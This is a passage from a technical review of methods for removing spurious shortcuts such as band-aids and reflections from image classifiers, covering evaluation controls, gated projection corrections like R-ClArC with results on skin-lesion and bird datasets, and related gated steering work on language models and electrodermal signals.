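| Same images with and without the artifact | Dependence on the artifact's presence or absence | Whether core features suffered |
| Test set with equal groups | The effect of group sizes on the score | Whether errors come from damage or leftover shortcut |
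| Random directions of equal rank | The cost of deleting that many dimensions | Whether any further loss is inflation or damage |
| Head refitted after the edit | Deleted information, as opposed to a poorly matched head | Whether the new head has found the shortcut again |
| Classes that never occur with the artifact | Damage to the features that separate those classes | Damage to the class that has the artifact |

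With paired images, counting changed predictions is better than comparing accuracies, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the accuracy. Pasting something onto an image can also change the predictions of a network that has no shortcut. Random patches pasted in the same place, like those in the ImageNet tests by Hesse and colleagues, can be used to estimate that effect.

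#### Random directions

The control with random directions comes from *Amnesic Probing* (2020). Removing many directions can harm a model whatever they represent, so the paper also removed an equal number of random directions. It counted a property's directions as important only if removing them did more harm than removing the random ones. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) applies the same rule to every removal and attributes to the removed directions only the loss beyond what random removal causes.

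Comparison with random projections has exposed a weakness in iterative nullspace projection. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that in two of three cases, random projections harmed the main task more than the method's targeted ones did. This never happened with LEACE or with a projection based on the difference between means. A likely reason is the number of dimensions deleted. For part-of-speech tags, the iterative method deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Deleting that many at random removes on average 47 per cent of the squared length of any feature, compared with 2 per cent for 17, the number LEACE deleted.

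One random baseline isn't enough, because a researcher could declare a feature irrelevant through luck. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and kept only a few random directions of their representations. Keeping three sometimes matched the original accuracy and sometimes left it far lower. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) drew 10 random directions for each of 472 combinations of concept and language model. Deleting the concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3 per cent on average, while deleting random directions reduced it only by the amount expected by chance, one divided by the number of dimensions. The paper didn't measure accuracy on a task.

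Deleting a random direction is an easy control to pass when the edit to an image classifier deletes only one direction. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction removes on average 0.2 per cent of the squared length of a class direction, so almost any real effect will exceed the control. The loss of inflated accuracy and real damage will both exceed it, because both depend on which direction is deleted. The control is more useful when an edit deletes many directions or units.

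#### Refitting and giving the label back

An edited network with a refitted head needs to be compared with the unedited network after its head is refitted on the same data. Otherwise, an improvement caused by the new data could be mistaken for a sign that the edit preserved information. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* reports results for feature removal both with and without a retrained classifier, which at least distinguishes deleted information from a mismatched head.

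*Amnesic Probing* has a second control that suits the question of inflation even better. After deleting a property, it adds the property's true value back to the activations as a separate input and trains the model further. If performance recovers, the drop came from losing the property itself; otherwise, the edit also removed something else. In all three cases in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, performance recovered better after LEACE or mean projection than after the iterative method.

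This control could also be used with images. After projecting out a band-aid direction, one could give the head a single extra input, 1 for a band-aid and 0 for none, refit it, and test it on data with the original bias. The artifact's contribution is the accuracy this recovers beyond what refitting without the extra input recovers. Any accuracy that stays lost points to damage. This method doesn't require choosing a reference model, but a recorded label may be more reliable than the network's own detection of the band-aid and so restore more accuracy than the edit removed.

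#### Classes without the artifact

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) tests whether explanation methods can reveal unknown shortcuts. It divides its results into four groups, by whether an image belongs to the artifact's class and whether it contains the artifact. In its example, the classes are circles and squares, and only circles have added noise in training. The same four groups would suit a test of removal, where an edit should not affect results on squares without noise.

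With only two classes, though, the artifact's absence can inflate accuracy on clean squares, just as it did on malignant lesions. A task with more classes allows a stricter test, using two classes that never occur with the artifact in training. Because the artifact is absent from both, any accuracy at telling them apart must come from other features. If an edit makes the network confuse these two classes more often, the lost accuracy wasn't inflated by this artifact.

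In the ten-class bird dataset used by Bareeva and colleagues, nine of the classes never occurred with the background objects. After projection, EfficientNet-B0 apparently gave all clean bird images the same label. The shortcut could not have helped the network tell those nine classes apart, so losing it can't explain why the network stopped distinguishing them.

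## Applying the correction only when the artifact is detected

An image without the artifact needs no correction, so any damage a projection does to it is avoidable. Bareeva and colleagues therefore decide for each image whether to apply the projection. They call this reactive correction, or R-ClArC when it uses the projection from P-ClArC. Delzer and Bender left R-ClArC out of their independent comparison because it was too recent.

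### From the first pass to the second

The method keeps all the network's weights frozen and works in four steps:

1. The image passes through the whole network, which produces its activations a at the chosen layer and an ordinary prediction.
2. A gate, meaning a rule or detector, lists the artifacts to remove from this image. If the list is empty, the ordinary prediction stands.
3. Otherwise, a projection removes the directions of the listed artifacts from a, and no others.
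4. The edited activations pass through the head, which gives the corrected prediction.

The layers before the edit don't run again, so a flagged image costs only one more pass through the head. For a list of several artifacts, the projection is

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z),

where the columns of V are the listed directions and z is the mean activation of images that contain none of the listed artifacts. If the directions overlap, subtracting them one by one would remove the shared part twice, and the factor (VᵀV)⁻¹ prevents this. A short list also deletes fewer dimensions. A bird photographed with two suspicious background objects loses two directions instead of all ten.

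Bareeva and colleagues tested three gates for selecting which artifacts to correct for. The class gate selects an artifact whenever the network predicts a class associated with it. On ISIC2019, it removes the band-aid direction if the prediction is an ordinary mole, the reflection direction if it is a benign keratosis, and the skin marker direction in either case. The artifact gate uses a linear classifier for each artifact to detect it in the same activations that the projection edits. The combined gate selects an artifact only if both other gates do.

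A class gate can treat a feature as spurious for one class and as core for another, which a constant projection (the same edit for every image) cannot do. The paper gives the example of a network that recognises horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Suppressing stripes only when the network predicts "horse" leaves its zebra predictions unchanged. The paper also suggests, but doesn't test, finer conditions, such as correcting only when an explanation method finds that the artifact influenced the prediction, or when an expert asks for it.

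### Results on skin lesions

In the next table, the number before each slash is accuracy on clean ISIC2019 images. The number after it is accuracy on the separate test set in which every image has a reflection superimposed.

| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% / 50.1% | 79.5% / 20.1% | 85.3% / 57.9% |
| Constant projection | 61.0% / 45.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
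| Class gate | 83.3% / 59.5% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% |
| Artifact gate | 83.0% / 46.2% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 83.5% / 59.8% |
| Combined gate | 83.0% / 50.3% | 79.2% / 27.4% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

The combined gate avoids nearly all of the accuracy loss on clean images. Constant projection lowered accuracy by 22.3 points for ResNet18 and 33.8 for EfficientNet-B0, while the combined gate lowered it by only 0.3 and 0.9.

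The combined gate is less effective at removing the artifact's influence. With it, ResNet18 kept its clean accuracy but scored only 50.3 per cent on images with a reflection, against 50.1 without any correction. In VGG16, which reflections misled most, constant projection raised accuracy to 56.8 per cent, while the combined gate raised it only to 27.4. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to gates that failed to fire when they should have.

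In the table, constant projection gained 36.7 points on these images in VGG16, and the artifact gate gained 7.5. If the correction helped the flagged images as much as it helps the average image, the gate flagged only about a fifth of these images. Yet the same reflection detector had classified 93.4 per cent of its hold-out images correctly. It was trained on images with natural reflections, and superimposed ones may produce somewhat different activations.

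The class gate did better on these images than the other two gates in all three networks, and it is the most convincing correction in the paper. It fires whenever the network predicts the class that reflections encourage, so it doesn't have to detect the reflection itself. With this gate, VGG16 lost 1.3 points on clean images and gained 27.6 on images with a reflection. F1 on the images with a reflection rose from 17.7 to 32.1, compared with 24.3 under constant projection.

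The class gate's gain in EfficientNet-B0 is doubtful. Accuracy on images with a reflection rose from 57.9 to 65.7 per cent, but F1 fell from 57.1 to 53.0. Constant projection had apparently made this network label every clean image an ordinary mole. If the edit also turns every image that the network first calls a keratosis into an ordinary mole, accuracy can rise simply because moles are the most common class. F1 on clean images fell from 82.0 to 71.6, which fits this explanation because it is about the drop expected if the network stopped recognising one of the eight classes.

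### Accuracy preserved because nothing changed

The bird datasets show the same problem more clearly. The table compares constant projection with the combined gate.

| Birds and network | Clean: none → constant → gated | With artifact: none → constant → gated |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, ResNet18 | 98.8 → 40.1 → 97.6% | 12.1 → 100 → 97.0% |
| Two classes, VGG16 | 98.8 → 59.9 → 98.8% | 27.3 → 0 → 27.3% |
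| Two classes, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 → 91.6 → 99.4% | 6.1 → 3.0 → 6.1% |
| Ten classes, ResNet18 | 93.3 → 3.6 → 93.3% | 100 → 100 → 100% |
| Ten classes, VGG16 | 91.8 → 4.6 → 91.8% | 97.0 → 100 → 97.0% |
| Ten classes, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 → 10.7 → 83.4% | 97.0 → 0 → 1.5% |

Gating improved ResNet18's accuracy on the two-class set, but the gated network may simply predict class 0 whenever the detector finds a green box. The percentages fit a test with 33 birds that have a box and 167 that don't, so the gated network classified 32 of the birds with a box correctly instead of 4, and only two fewer clean birds. Constant projection apparently made this network predict class 0 for every bird, and every bird with a box belongs to class 0. The test can't reveal whether the gated network follows such a rule because it contains no class 1 birds with a box.

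The combined gate left both accuracies unchanged in four of the six rows because of its class condition. The gate can fire only on images that the network assigns to a particular class, so the edit matters only if it moves them out of that class. On the two-class set, the box makes VGG16 predict class 1, and the gate fires on class 1. The projection makes this network assign every bird to class 1, so the prediction stays the same. On the ten-class set, the gate fires on class 0, and ResNet18's projection moves every image to class 0. The preserved 93.3 per cent is consistent with a correction that never changed a prediction. The correction couldn't have raised accuracy on birds with the objects either, since those birds all belong to the class the objects indicate and the network already classified them correctly.

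Explanation heatmaps can show less attribution to an artifact even when accuracy does not improve. In VGG16 on the two-class set, the share of attribution on the box dropped from 22.7 to 11.3 per cent with the combined gate, but accuracy on birds with a box stayed at 27.3 per cent.

EfficientNet-B0 on the ten-class set shows the opposite failure. Its clean accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, but its accuracy on birds with the background objects fell from 97.0 to 1.5 per cent. The 3.2 points correspond to about 30 birds, and the test contains only about 33 clean birds of class 0, the class with the objects, so the network seems to misclassify almost all birds of that class after the correction.

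The combined gate should have protected those clean birds, which contain none of the objects, so its failure suggests that the detectors flagged them anyway. The detectors' training images with objects all belong to class 0. If the clean training images came from all ten classes, as the paper's description suggests, a detector could do well by recognising class 0 birds instead of objects. Hold-out accuracy would barely reveal this, because only about one clean bird in twenty belongs to class 0. Taking the images with and without the artifact from the same class would help here, and the same precaution applies to the artifact direction.

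### What false alarms cost

A gate harms a clean image only when it fires on it, so

clean accuracy lost = α · L,

where α is the share of clean images that the gate flags and L is the drop in accuracy among those images. If false alarms strike at random, L is the loss that constant projection causes on clean images. For ResNet18 on ISIC2019 that is 22.3 points, so a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would cost about 1.1 points.

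False alarms are unlikely to be random, though. A linear detector tends to flag images that lie far along the artifact direction, and with a linear head, the change in score also grows with distance along that direction. So the images most likely to trigger a false alarm are often the ones the projection moves furthest. If L were 60 points among them, the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate would lower accuracy by 3 points. The loss can't exceed the false-alarm rate, which it reaches if every wrongly flagged image goes from right to wrong.

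Accuracy can also hide false alarms. With only the artifact gate, VGG16 lost six correct answers on clean birds in the two-class set. The projection makes this network assign every bird to class 1, so all six must have come from the 67 clean birds of class 0. That implies a false-alarm rate of about 9 per cent among those 67. The gate may have flagged as many of the 100 clean birds of class 1, but the network would still have classified them correctly.

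Using more detectors produces more false alarms. If each detector has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and they err independently, three detectors flag 14 per cent of clean images at least once, and ten flag 40 per cent. But each false alarm causes only one or two directions to be removed, which usually does less harm than removing all of them.

How much a gate helps overall depends on how common the artifact is. If 2 per cent of 10,000 images contain the artifact, a detector with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity flags 190 of the 200 artifact images and 490 of the 9,800 clean ones, so only 28 per cent of its alarms are correct. On a test set with five clean images for every artifact image, 79 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Bareeva and colleagues report hold-out accuracies between 92 and 100 per cent for their ISIC detectors, but they measured these on data enriched with artifact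 images, so the figures are a poor guide to how many alarms would be false in a clinic.

With these numbers and a loss of 22.3 points per false alarm, the gate lowers overall accuracy unless the projection raises accuracy by more than 57 points among the images the gate correctly flags. With a stricter threshold that gives 99 per cent specificity and 80 per cent sensitivity, a gain of 14 points is enough, but a fifth of the artifact images go uncorrected. Overall accuracy may not be the right thing to optimise. If the artifact is a band-aid next to a melanoma, preventing one missed diagnosis could matter more than avoiding misdiagnosing several harmless moles.

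### Who gets the edited model

A gate confines the projection's damage to people whose images contain the artifact or resemble images that do, but it doesn't make the projection itself less harmful. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the projection can still alter valid features in images that contain the artifact.

Their results for EfficientNet-B0 show how large this difference can be. The original ISIC2019 test data include images with naturally occurring artifacts, apparently 56 of them. Without correction, the network classified 47 correctly. With the combined gate it classified 33 correctly, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than a point. With the artifact gate alone, it classified 34 correctly, and its F1 score exactly matches that of a network that gives all 56 images the same label, almost certainly "ordinary mole". Some of the original 47 may have been right only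 because of the shortcut, but a network that gives every image the same label isn't using the lesions to classify them. On the same images, ResNet18 stayed at 45 correct and VGG16 rose from 44 to 47.

The people affected could be those who most need an accurate answer. A gate that detects skin markings, for example, may send the lesions that worried a dermatologist through the edited model. Patients with pale skin are also more likely to have the correction applied for a reflection that isn't there, because ResNet18 responds similarly to pale skin and reflections. The paper doesn't report false alarms by skin type.

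When the gate misses an artifact, the original model classifies the image with its shortcut intact. The same model classifies clean images, and it can be wrong about those too. The network that Hesse and colleagues trained treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy, and a gate that detects patches would never apply the correction to those images.

Because clean images keep the original head, a developer could fit a second head to the projected activations and use it only for flagged images. This would recover the accuracy lost because the frozen head doesn't match the projected activations, but not the accuracy lost because the edit deleted useful information. A clinic could also send flagged images to a dermatologist, or ask for a new photograph without the band-aid. With any of these options, it would need to measure accuracy separately for flagged and unflagged images, with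 and without the artifact.

### Partial gates and gates inside the layer

An on-off gate treats a detector's 51 per cent the same as its 99 per cent. A gentler version would multiply the edit by the estimated probability p that the artifact is present:

h(a) = a − p · v vᵀ(a − z).

With a linear head, this also multiplies the change in score by p, so a low-confidence false alarm is less likely to change the prediction for a clean image. However, when the detector correctly flags an artifact with low confidence, part of the artifact remains.

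Bareeva and colleagues didn't test this, but Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tried something similar on language models in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They multiply each unit's activation by one minus the probability that it came from the unwanted concept. An activation with a probability of 70 per cent keeps 30 per cent of its value, and activations far outside the concept's usual range are unchanged. Of the five methods they compared, this one worsened the model's text predictions least, and it removed the concept about as well as the others.

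A gate can also select which units to shift. Ordinary gated steering adds a fixed vector to a language model's activations when the context requires it, and this shifts every unit. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) shifts a unit only if it reliably distinguishes the unwanted behaviour from the wanted one and its current value fits the unwanted one better. In Gemma-3 4B, 6.52 per cent of continuations were toxic without steering. With a limit on how much general ability the model could lose, an existing gated method reduced this to 3.52 per cent, and adding the unit-level gates reduced it to 0.48 per cent. Unit-level gates therefore address the damage to correctly flagged inputs, which a gate on the whole input does not. But toxicity and fluency are very different measures from diagnostic accuracy, and the later layers were not refitted in these experiments.

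### Gated and constant edits compared elsewhere

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, compared gated with constant steering. They trained a linear classifier to detect from a language model's activations when it was about to give a stereotyped answer, and added a corrective vector only then. All six models they tested on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite social stereotypes, were more accurate with gated than with constant steering. In Llama-3 8B, constant steering lowered accuracy from 71.0 to 62.2 per cent, while gated steering raised it to 90.2 per cent.

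The comparison probably overstates the gate's benefit. Its detector was both trained and tested on BBQ questions, so false alarms and misses should be rarer there than on unfamiliar text. Two of the six models also have identical results, to the second decimal, for constant steering without example questions, which looks like a copying error. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, gated steering lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. But the detector's training data included MMLU questions too, and the paper gives no MMLU results for constant steering, so it is unclear how much the gate limited the loss.

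In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) use each input to decide whether to correct an image classifier and where in the network to do it. They first took pairs of images with and without a visual cue, such as a misleading background. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image and measured how far the prediction moved towards the prediction for the cue-free image. This undid most of the cue's effect in early layers but stopped working later, typically 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations.

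Their correction, Evidence Reset, acts before that point. For each image, a small network selects a layer to correct, or none, and a second network fills in the cue's location from the surrounding activations. The classifier stays frozen. On Waterbirds, worst group accuracy rose from 75.8 to 93.8 per cent, and average accuracy fell from 96.8 to 96.3. On UrbanCars, worst group accuracy rose from 47.7 to 77.3 per cent, with almost no change in the average.

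The option not to intervene is the part of the method that resembles a gate. Averaged over both datasets, accuracy on images whose cue agreed with the label was 96.9 per cent with the option and 95.3 per cent without it. Worst-group accuracy was also slightly higher with the option, so it did not weaken the correction. But Wang and Lu give the method a mask that marks where the cue is, even at test time. A hospital would first have to find the band-aid itself, and its detection errors would add to the reported losses.

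R-ClArC edits the activations after the last convolutional layer, by which point local control has been lost. It can still remove a cue that has spread across the image if the cue lies along the direction it projects out, because the projection changes the whole activation vector and not just one location. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same networks.

### A gate that cleaned the signal but not the decision

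A gate can also control how much the input is corrected before it reaches a classifier. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification*, tested this on electrodermal activity, the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal. Movement disturbs the recordings. At each time t, their network estimates the probability p(t) that the signal contains an artifact and a correction r(t), then adds p(t) · r(t) to the signal.

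They trained the network on 33 of 43 recordings that experts had cleaned by hand. Across all 43, it ranked contaminated moments above clean ones with a median AUC of 0.94 and reduced the error within the artifacts by 17.8 per cent. They then applied it, without further training, to recordings of 11 people whose balance was disturbed by a virtual-reality system. They tested how well five kinds of classifier could distinguish the seconds after a disturbance from the seconds before it, using either the raw or the repaired signal.

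The repair didn't help. Balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, changed by between −1.35 and +0.93 points. Only two of the changes were statistically distinguishable from zero, and both were losses. About 93 per cent of predictions stayed the same, 3.46 per cent went from wrong to right, and 3.71 per cent went from right to wrong.

One reason is that the gate intervened too much. Its average probability was typically about three times the actual share of contaminated signal. In 57.4 per cent of the windows from the expert-cleaned recordings, the features used by one classifier needed no change, but the gate changed them in every one of those windows. It also added small bumps that resemble real skin responses, and detection of those responses got worse in all 43 recordings. Replacing the gradual gate with an on-off version cut the share of altered samples from 99.8 to 25.0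 per cent, but response detection was still worse than on the raw signal.

There was also little to gain from the repair, since artifacts made up an estimated 4.6 per cent of the virtual-reality recordings. When the researchers deliberately added more artifacts and gave the repair method their exact locations, the most sensitive classifier recovered only 3.3 points and another recovered nothing.

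Unlike R-ClArC, the experiment edits inputs rather than activations, and the researchers trained each classifier anew on the repaired signals, which let it adapt. The artifacts also mostly disturbed the measurement rather than providing a known shortcut to the label. With 11 participants, the study can rule out large benefits but not small ones. It does show that neither an accurate detector nor a cleaner signal guarantees better decisions, so counting corrected and corrupted predictions is a useful check on any gate.

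Chai and colleagues also found that the usual argument for cleaning can mislead. Windows that the gate changed little were 11.25 points easier to classify than windows it changed a lot, but within individual participants the difference was 0.07 points. The larger gap arose because a few people had both noisier recordings and signals that were harder to classify, so it doesn't show that artifacts cause errors. Similarly, if band-aids are more common in skin images from a clinic that sees difficult cases, lower accuracy on images with band-aids would not mean that suppressing the band-aid could restore it.
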